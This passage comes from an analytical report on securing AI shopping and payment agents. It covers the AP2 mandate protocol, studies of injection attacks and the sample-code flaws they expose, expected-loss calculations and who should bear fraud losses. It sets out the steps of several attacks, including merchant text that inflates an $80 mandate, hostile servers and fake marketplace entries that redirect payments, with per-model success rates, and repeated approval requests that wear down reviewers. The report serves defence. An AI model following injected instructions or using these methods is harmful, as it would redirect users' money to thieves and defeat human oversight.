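Another attack, meant to make the agent reveal a different customer's data, succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and the agent partly attempted the disclosure in 3 more. Mandates don't prevent this, because reading somebody's stored address isn't a payment. To prevent it, the credential provider's software would have to check each request against the identity of the person who logged in.

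Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 and demonstrated an attack on a user who had left the agent to shop alone. The user wanted one camera for no more than $50. The shopping agent consisted of several cooperating models, and one of them had the job of comparing proposed mandates with the user's request. The attack went like this:

1. An update to that model's prompt had loosened its rule, so that it accepted differences the circumstances seemed to justify.
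2. The merchant's catalogue stated that a $50 purchase might need authority for up to $80. The merchant's pricing tool returned the same range and named no payee.
3. The agent drafted a Payment Mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on who could receive the money. The loosened model raised no objection.
4. The trusted surface showed a camera with an expected price of $50 and presented the $80 maximum and the missing payee limit as room for checkout costs. The user approved.
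5. The merchant charged $80 for the camera, and the agent signed.

Every signature was valid, and the protocol would have stopped the merchant from charging $800. The tool therefore met the second meaning of "secured", which requires a limit on the loss, but not the strictest one, because the merchant got the user's $50 limit raised.

The user saw the $80, so this was partly a failure of human approval. A screen that repeats the merchant's explanation might do even worse than the short descriptions that Hossain and colleagues tested. Aviv and colleagues want the screen to show the exact maximum and to state plainly when the mandate doesn't limit the payee.

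Their more reliable remedy is a fixed rule outside the model. A merchant's text may include a price, but it can never be grounds for a higher limit, and software refuses any mandate whose maximum exceeds the user's limit. For this to work, the user's $50 limit has to reach the software without passing through anything the merchant can influence, for example by the user typing it into a form.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that looks for weaknesses in AP2 systems and tried it on 18 weaknesses planted in their own test system. It found all nine that involved things like stolen identities and reused approvals, but only five of the nine that let an attacker get the agent to produce or accept a mandate that differs from the user's wishes. A clean scan would therefore be weak evidence that nobody can steer the agent.

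### Flaws in the software around the payment

An attacker may not need to trick the model. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, Ariel University, July 2026) reports 14 weaknesses in AP2's sample code. One lets two requests spend the same payment token. In another, a credential provider checks the mandate but not who sent it. A third lets a program accept a token that the issuer has already cancelled.

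Louck found 13 of the 14 by reading the code and confirmed one on a running system, where a merchant's tools responded to a program that had not identified itself. That one and two others appear only in the Python version of the sample code, not in the Go version. Eight occur in both versions, and Louck attributes the remaining three to the protocol itself. One of those three is that AP2 doesn't require mandates to limit the payee, the gap that was available to the camera merchant.

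Google's bug-reporting programme declined the AP2 reports, and Louck attributes this to the low tier they fell into. The refusal doesn't show whether the flaws are real. Their importance depends on how many companies copy the sample code into their own products, and nobody has published a count.

The double-spending flaw is a race condition, and it could affect any spending limit. For example, the company might have $10,000 left in its monthly budget when two $8,000 payments arrive together. One copy of the program checks the first payment and finds $10,000 available. Before it subtracts that payment, a second copy checks the other payment and also finds $10,000. Both payments go out, for a total of $16,000.

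In a timing experiment, Louck found that a single copy of such a program never spent twice. With two copies running, double spending happened in 30% of trials when the gap between the check and the subtraction was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. An attacker who timed the requests exactly could make it happen every time. The remedy is to combine the check and the subtraction into a single step that nothing can interrupt, which databases have long supported. Louck saw no double spending in 200 trials after this change.

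Aviv and colleagues demonstrated several more attacks that leave every mandate intact. In one, a small merchant obtains a payment token belonging to a rival's customer because the credential provider they share stores its merchants' approvals together. A company can't fix this itself and has to ask its provider how it keeps customers apart. In another, an impostor gets the agent to fall back to the older version of AP2, which lacks some protection against reused approvals. An agent should refuse the purchase rather than fall back.

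A third attack exploits the information that payment companies use to decide whether a purchase looks risky. AP2 describes this information as collected by the trusted surface, but in the sample code the shopping agent fills it in and nobody checks where it came from. A thief with a stolen card can run his own agent and report that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. Payment companies should accept such a report only from a source that can sign it.

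### Payment addresses supplied by strangers

Louck also tested two systems in which agents hire and pay each other, often in cryptocurrency. CoralOS is a server that coordinates agents and can hire more from other servers. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a kit for building agents that find each other through a shared directory.

When CoralOS hires a remote agent, it asks the remote server for the wallet address to pay. Louck ran CoralOS's own code against a hostile server, which returned an attacker's address. CoralOS set that address as the payment recipient without checking it. Louck stopped before transferring money because the service that hands out test currency had limited the requests.

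No language model chose that address, so better models wouldn't prevent the attack. A list of permitted addresses would, if the payer kept it where the remote server couldn't access it. Neither the three platforms nor the agent kits that Mellafe Zuvic audited have such a list by default. The list would also cause the same problem as with the caterer: when an agent needed to hire someone new, that person's address wouldn't be on it.

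The model matters more in a second attack on CoralOS, which downloads descriptions of available agents from a marketplace without verifying them. Louck served it a false description of a payment service that directed payments to the attacker's wallet, and then ran eight models 180 times each to see which wallet they would choose:

| Model | Chose the attacker's wallet |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
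| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku is a small, cheap model, so price alone doesn't predict resistance. The best current models are newer than all of these. The test's most useful result may be that all 1,440 trials cost 72 cents in total, so a thief could afford to practise on a model thousands of times before approaching a real company.

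In Fetch.ai's kit, an agent looks up where to send a message in the directory and uses the result without checking it. When Louck set up a false directory, the kit sent the attacker a message containing a mock payment credential. The kit also stores an agent's wallet keys in an unencrypted file, so another program on the same computer may be able to steal them.

Another flaw in the kit can lose money even without an attacker. On first use, the software creates two random wallet keys, gives one to the agent and saves the other. When the agent restarts, it loads the saved key and so has a different wallet. Any money sent to the first wallet is out of reach, because the software never saved that wallet's key. A company testing a payment agent should therefore restart it before giving it real funds.

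Louck's defence, PCAT, is a program that sits between the agents and the services they pay. It requires signatures on directory entries, ties wallet addresses to registered identities and makes budget checks uninterruptible. It stopped most of the attacks that passed through it and blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests. Louck chose both the attacks and the requests, so PCAT could do worse in an outside test. PCAT also can't reach fourteen of the weaknesses, including AP2's missing payee limit.

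Tying a wallet address to an identity would have stopped the hostile CoralOS server from supplying a wallet that its owner hadn't registered, but it wouldn't stop a thief who registers his own identity and wallet under a name like the caterer's.

### How much the demonstrations prove

None of these studies involved stolen money. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public AP2 system existed, Debi and colleagues used made-up data, and Louck used throwaway wallets. The studies show that certain attacks can work under stated conditions, but not how often thieves try them or what share of real attempts would succeed.

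The number of weaknesses is also a poor measure of danger. Louck counts 33 across the three platforms, but one of those is a combination of three others, and another researcher might group them differently. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk. When they asked eight outside experts to score a sample, 92.5% of the experts' ratings matched their own. That agreement is about how bad an attack would be if it happened, and nobody had data on how likely it was.

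Published reports of attacks on working products have a related limitation, because security companies and researchers choose which attacks to publish, and successful attacks make better reports than failed ones. Victims may also keep a loss quiet or never learn that an agent caused it. A company therefore can't work out its own risk by counting these reports, and a lack of reports doesn't show that a product is safe. The British fraud figures at least count confirmed losses in the same way every year.

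### Accurate records of a wrong purchase

Signed mandates also serve as evidence after something goes wrong. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Aashis Luitel, Fortune, 2026) describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

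This can happen if the person gave the agent general permission to use a shopping account weeks earlier. The retailer sees that the permission is still valid and fills the order without knowing about the instruction not to buy.

AP2 would help in this case because a merchant that follows the protocol must receive a signed mandate before completing the order, and the person never signed one. But if the agent can still log in to an ordinary shop with a saved card, it can buy the shirt there without a mandate.

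The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions as they happen. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the user's instruction to the final charge across every company involved.

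Such evidence doesn't always favour the user. In the camera case, the records would show that the user approved a maximum of $80 and the merchant charged $80. The original request for a camera costing no more than $50 isn't in either mandate. Unless the agent's provider kept that request and will produce it, the signed records would support the merchant.

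## Calculating the risk that remains and deciding who bears it

A company that has put all these layers around its payment tool can still lose money. A rough estimate of how much multiplies five numbers:

expected loss = attempts × chance of tricking the model × chance the rules miss × chance the call-back misses × loss per success

Suppose thieves send 20 emails containing hidden instructions to the company with 500 invoices a month. Each email has a 5% chance of tricking the model into requesting a payment to the thief. The rules miss 10% of those requests, the phone call to the supplier misses 20% of the ones the rules let through, and software caps each payment at $10,000. These figures are hypothetical.

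| Stage | Attacks left per month |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20 |
| Model tricked | 1 |
| Past the rules | 0.1 |
| Past the call-back | 0.02 |

The expected loss is 0.02 × $10,000, or $200 a month. If the clerk calls the phone number printed on the invoice, the thief answers and the check provides no protection, so the expected loss rises to $1,000 a month.

At 0.02 thefts a month, the company would lose nothing in most years and $10,000 about once every four years. It would therefore take a long time to learn from its own losses whether its checks work, because even with the useless call-back it has about a 30% chance of a year without a theft, compared with about 79% with the good one.

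The estimate also leaves out forged invoices that name a new account, which only the call-back can stop. One forged invoice a year for the full $10,000 adds $2,000 to the expected annual loss, nearly as much as the $2,400 from 240 hostile emails. Halving the chance that the call-back misses a fraudulent payment would save $2,200 a year, compared with $1,200 for halving the chance that an email tricks the model.

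### When the chances do not multiply

Multiplying these rates assumes that the layers fail independently. Of the 20 emails, one would trick the model, two would get past the rules and four would get past the call-back. If these failures are unrelated, one email will rarely cause all three. But a thief who has studied the company may write one email that tricks the model, stays within the payment limits and comes with a convincing story for the clerk. That would mean one theft and a $10,000 loss each month. The same failure rates therefore allow any expected loss from $0 a month, if no email gets past all three layers, to $10,000.

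The multiplication is correct if each rate describes only the attacks that got past the earlier layers. If the call-back misses 20% of all false payments but 60% of those that satisfy the rules, the calculation should use 60%, and the expected loss is $600 a month.

A company could estimate that rate by planting harmless test invoices that pass its rules and counting how many its staff would pay. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If staff missed two of ten, the true rate could be from about 6% to 51% (at 95% confidence), which corresponds to $60 to $510 a month.

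One break-in can also defeat several layers at once. If the supplier file holds both account numbers and phone numbers, a thief who can edit it can change the account numbers the rules check against and the phone numbers the clerk calls. Suppose this has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each month and would cost $100,000. It then adds $100 a month to the expected loss, half as much as all the hostile emails add. Better call-backs wouldn't reduce that amount, but keeping the phone numbers in a separate system controlled by a different person would reduce it.

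### Caps, delays and reversals

The $10,000 in the estimate comes from the cap. American victims of business email compromise lost an average of about $123,000 per complaint in 2025. If each theft were that large, the expected loss from the same 0.02 thefts a month would be about $2,460 a month.

The monthly maximum of $100,000 for new and changed accounts holds no matter how wrong the other figures are, as long as the software enforces the limit of 10 payments and recognises which accounts are new. But the expected loss depends on every guess in the calculation.

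A delay gives people another chance to catch a false payment. If the company holds first payments for five days and somebody discovers half the false ones in that time, the expected loss falls to $100 a month. Staff who discover one could also stop others still on hold, which would reduce the damage in a bad month. But a supplier who expects to wait 30 days for payment won't complain within five, so somebody at the company has to check the payments during the delay.

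Reversing payments lowers the average loss but doesn't reliably lower the maximum. If banks recovered 30% of stolen money on average, the company would expect to lose $140 a month instead of $200. But in any one theft, the thief may have moved all the money before anyone asks for it back.

### What the Aljumaily study measured

In a November 2026 study, Aljumaily and colleagues examined rules, human review and taint tracking together. They used 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools were for reading and seven were for actions such as sending email, deleting files and changing industrial settings, but none made payments. A scoring program compared the agent's actions with what the user's request authorised, independently of the defence.

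The researchers built four rule checkers that varied in strictness. The weakest only restricted which tools the agent could use, while the strictest gave the agent permissions specific to its task and restricted where confidential data could go.

The researchers tried the 33 disguised calls directly on the checkers. They also ran complete tasks with two small open-weight models, of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 156 attack episodes for each pairing of model and defence. They counted an attack as successful if its harmful action was carried out.

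| Rules | Disguised calls admitted, out of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 66% | 86% |
| Permitted tools only | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks of values | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Careful checks of values | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the task | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Careful checks let through far fewer disguised calls than simple checks did, but they did no better in the runs with real models. This is probably because the planted texts in those runs didn't try different disguises. A company that tested its rules only with such texts would see no benefit from the careful checks, and might leave openings for a thief who tries different disguises.

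The larger model did worse under the strictest rules because it followed the planted instructions more often, proposing the attacker's call in 84% of episodes compared with 64% for the smaller model. The rules determined which attacks could succeed, but the model affected how often they did.

All 14 attacks that got past the strictest rules, two with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, came from one task. The user had asked for a report on pressure readings, and the planted text made the agent write a false one. The 156 episodes covered 13 tasks, or 12 episodes per task, so the attack apparently succeeded every time with the larger model. The 7.7% rate therefore represents one task in 13. An agent that mostly did tasks like that one would have a much higher rate. Payments to new accounts pose the same problem.

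The low rates under the strictest rules also partly result from how the test was designed, because those rules permitted exactly what the scoring program counted as authorised. A company's policy is unlikely to match what it intends to allow so closely.

Filtering did surprisingly well in the same runs. The researchers marked untrusted text and asked the same model to detect attacks in it. Without any fixed rules, this reduced successful attacks to 10% on the smaller model and to none on the larger one. But the attack texts were fixed in advance rather than revised to fool the detector.

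The rules unexpectedly helped the smaller model even when there was no attacker. Without them, it made unauthorised calls in 40% of the harmless episodes and completed 50% of the tasks. With the strictest rules, which blocked those calls, it completed 71%.

### What the Aljumaily study simulated

The study simulated human review with a formula that started with a 90% chance of catching a harmful request and became less reliable as requests accumulated. After ten earlier requests, the chance was about 44%, before any further reduction for workload. The study also simulated the worst-case attacker, using a model that always obeyed him and tried every available attack.

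Against that attacker, human review without fixed rules eventually let a severe action through in every episode, even when taint tracking helped decide what needed review. With a tireless reviewer, this still happened in 92.6% of episodes. Repetition explains most of the failure. A reviewer who independently catches 90% of harmful requests has about a 93% chance of letting through at least one of 25 (1 − 0.9^25). The people in the approval experiments often caught far less than 90%.

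Review was more useful behind the strictest rules. The study scored harm from 0 to 10 by the worst action that ran. Harm averaged 0.69 with the rules alone and 0.26 when actions that followed untrusted input were also reviewed. Reviewing only the most severe actions made no difference, because the rules had already blocked them. By the same reasoning, a clerk's time is better spent reviewing new accounts that the rules allow than payments they would refuse.

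The researchers then limited how many approval requests the agent could make in one episode, and software refused any requests beyond the limit. The table shows the effect with human review and taint tracking but no fixed rules.

| Requests allowed | Episodes with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
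| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

Under the strictest rules, no severe action got through even without a limit on requests, and allowing only one request reduced the remaining harm from 0.24 to 0.04.

The earlier estimate of $200 a month also assumes each false payment gets one chance at approval. Suppose the call-back's 20% failure rate comes from busy clerks who skip the call. An agent that can submit the same payment five times then has a 67% chance of reaching a clerk who skips it (1 − 0.8^5), and the expected loss rises to about $670 a month. Software could prevent repeated attempts by locking an invoice after one refusal until a clerk reopens it. A limit for each invoice is safer than one for the whole company, because a thief could use up a shared limit with junk invoices and delay the caterer's payment.

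The simulation also shows how one layer can depend on another. To save reviewers' time under the second-strongest rules, the researchers sent only the most extreme actions for review unless taint tracking had flagged the session. When the tracking failed completely, severe actions got through in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 1.7% when reviewers routinely saw a wider range of actions. A company would create the same weakness if its clerks skipped the phone call whenever software labelled an account number as trusted.

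The conclusion about repeated requests is sound, but the percentages are much less reliable. A real clerk who sees the same strange payment five times might become suspicious and investigate, while the simulated reviewer only gets worse. The simulation also assumed that filters weaken with repeated attempts until they nearly always fail, but the larger model's filter blocked every attack in the study's real runs. Those attacks didn't adapt, so the assumption could still be right for a more determined attacker.

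### What payment law provides

Existing law was written for cases in which a thief deceives a person, so it is unclear who bears the loss when a thief deceives an agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 analysis from a British security think tank, gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that makes the agent use new bank details. The owner never approves the payment or clicks on anything malicious.

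British law offers two ways to get the money back. One is the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require banks to promptly refund payments the customer didn't authorise. But a customer can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent the job. RUSI points out that permission to settle an invoice doesn't necessarily include permission to follow hidden instructions in it. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts is also narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and the rules don't make clear which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent.

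The other way is the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim sends the money himself. According to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, the sending bank must reimburse the customer in most cases and then splits the cost equally with the receiving bank, up to a cap of £85,000. For an £800 payment, each bank would bear £400.

The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so the business in the example would qualify. But the rules describe a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and RUSI finds it unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. A bank could therefore argue that the payment was authorised and that nobody deceived the customer.

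A mid-sized company like the one with 500 invoices falls outside the reimbursement scheme, so it would have to argue that it hadn't authorised the payment. That argument seems stronger after an injection than after an ordinary forgery, where the agent paid the account on the invoice as the company had instructed.

EU law has much the same gap, because the British regulations implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive, of 2015. The directive requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but it also treats a transfer as correctly executed if the money went to the account number in the instruction, even if the agent supplied a thief's number. The newer rules on name checks can make the bank liable if it didn't do the check.

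EU and British rules also require strong customer authentication, but an agent can't provide a fingerprint or answer a phone prompt in the usual way. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, that shows the user has already authenticated. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consultancy Reply, explains that under the European rules an autonomous purchase must either be tied to a specific amount and payee or rest on a mandate the user gave beforehand. A bank that skips required authentication generally has to bear the loss from an unauthorised payment, so it has good reason to insist on one or the other. But even with proof that the user authenticated a mandate, it can still be unclear whether the mandate covered a payment to a thief.

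UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, argued that agents don't in principle need different treatment from other technology, but acknowledged that existing law is unclear about liability for them. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises the more basic problem of how to uphold the deterministic requirements of payment law when AI systems don't behave deterministically.

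### How banks have responded

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). In their report, the banks said customers were keen on the technology but unsure whether they would be protected, or whom to go to if something went wrong. The banks also worried that agents might enter card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

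The six banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment. Such a record would help any party that had acted properly. Banks have a particular interest in it because, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank without one may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

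Some American banks have gone further and restricted agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Bank of America is limiting their access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also plans to block agents. Besides worrying about fraud, the banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts or products that pay more.

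Banks have begun warning customers that they could be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from these mistakes to customers (PYMNTS, 2026, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*).

### Making the user pay

The best argument for leaving the loss with the company using the agent is that it chooses the agent, sets the payment limits and decides whether anyone calls the supplier. It can also prevent many losses cheaply. In the running example, a proper call-back reduces the expected loss from hostile emails from $1,000 to $200 a month. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 10 new accounts would cost about $133 at $40 an hour.

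If the company bears the whole loss, it spends $133 on calls to save $800. If the bank refunds everything, the company saves nothing by making the calls and may stop making them. Counting only these savings, the calls are worthwhile to the company as long as the bank refunds less than about 83% of each loss.

This argument is much weaker for an ordinary shopper, who has no finance department and can't test how easily a model is tricked. If shoppers bore the loss, some might set tight spending limits, but many would probably take a risk they don't understand or avoid agents entirely. Banks and agent providers would also have less reason to prevent fraud.

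### Making the bank pay

Unlike a payer, a bank can freeze a suspicious account or notice that many strangers are suddenly sending money to it. The equal split in the British scheme gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that thieves use, because it pays half the cost of missing one. A bank can also spread losses across millions of customers, while one stolen payment could ruin a small business.

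However, the bank usually can't see the invoice or what the customer told the agent. Its fraud software may also suit agents poorly. Freshfields says many systems treat a rapid series of payments as a sign of a stolen account, though an agent can legitimately make such a series in seconds. The firm warns that extending the British scheme to agents could expose banks to large losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly. Banks could respond by improving detection, but they could also block agents, as some American banks have done without any such rule.

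### Making the merchant pay

Holding the merchant liable makes sense when the merchant steered the agent, as with the $50 camera that sold for $80. Taking back the money removes the merchant's reason to steer agents. A merchant is also well placed to ask the user to confirm an unusual order.

An honest merchant may have no way to know that an agent misunderstood its user. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Many believed agents were already buying from their sites, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. If merchants had to refund every mistaken purchase, they would have a reason to demand signed mandates, and perhaps to turn away agents without them.

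Merchant liability does little about a forged invoice, because the real caterer never received the money and is still waiting for it. If a supplier protected its mailbox poorly and a thief used it to send the false bank details, the supplier could reasonably bear part of the loss. That would encourage suppliers to secure their email, which the payer cannot do for them.

### Making the agent's provider pay

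The provider may be the only party that can make the agent harder to trick. A single customer has little reason to pay for that work. If better training reduced the chance of tricking the model from 5% to 1%, the company in the example would save $160 a month. A provider responsible for the losses of 1,000 such customers would save $160,000 a month, which could pay for a lot of testing. The provider could also detect an attack on one customer and protect the rest.

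However, a provider can't make a customer ring its suppliers, and even a perfect model would pay some forged invoices. Making providers fully liable would probably lead them to raise prices or restrict agents to verified payees. Full liability might not work for an open-weight model that a company downloads and runs itself, unless another firm sells the finished agent and accepts responsibility for it.

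A single attack can also cause losses at many companies at once. A thousand companies, each with an expected loss of $200 a month, would together lose $200,000 in an average month. If one new attack tricked all their agents and passed the same weak checks, and each company had a $100,000 monthly ceiling, they could lose $100 million in a single month. A provider that promises to cover losses would need enough reserves or insurance for that month, or it could go bankrupt and leave customers' claims unpaid.

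### Splitting the loss

It is hard to charge the loss to whoever was responsible for the layer that failed, because a theft succeeds only if every layer in its path fails. When a thief uses an injection to change the caterer's account number and steal a payment, the model has followed the injected instructions, the company's rules have allowed the new account, the clerk has missed the change, and the receiving bank has let the thief collect the money. Each party can blame the others, and a small business may not be able to afford a long dispute over an $8,000 payment.

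Fixed shares are easier to apply, as in the equal split between British banks. A similar rule for agents could give the user, the provider and the banks each a share of the loss, so all of them would gain from preventing fraud. The user's share would need to be large enough to keep the phone calls worthwhile but small enough for a shopper to bear. No fixed division gives everyone exactly the right incentive, and none of these sources provides the data to calculate the best division.

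Contracts can settle part of the question sooner. Freshfields suggests that banks consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract, and a company buying an accounts-payable agent could ask for similar terms. The company could also give its bank a written mandate that allows the agent to pay only accounts in the verified supplier file. A payment to any other account would then be much harder to describe as authorised, and the bank could refuse it.
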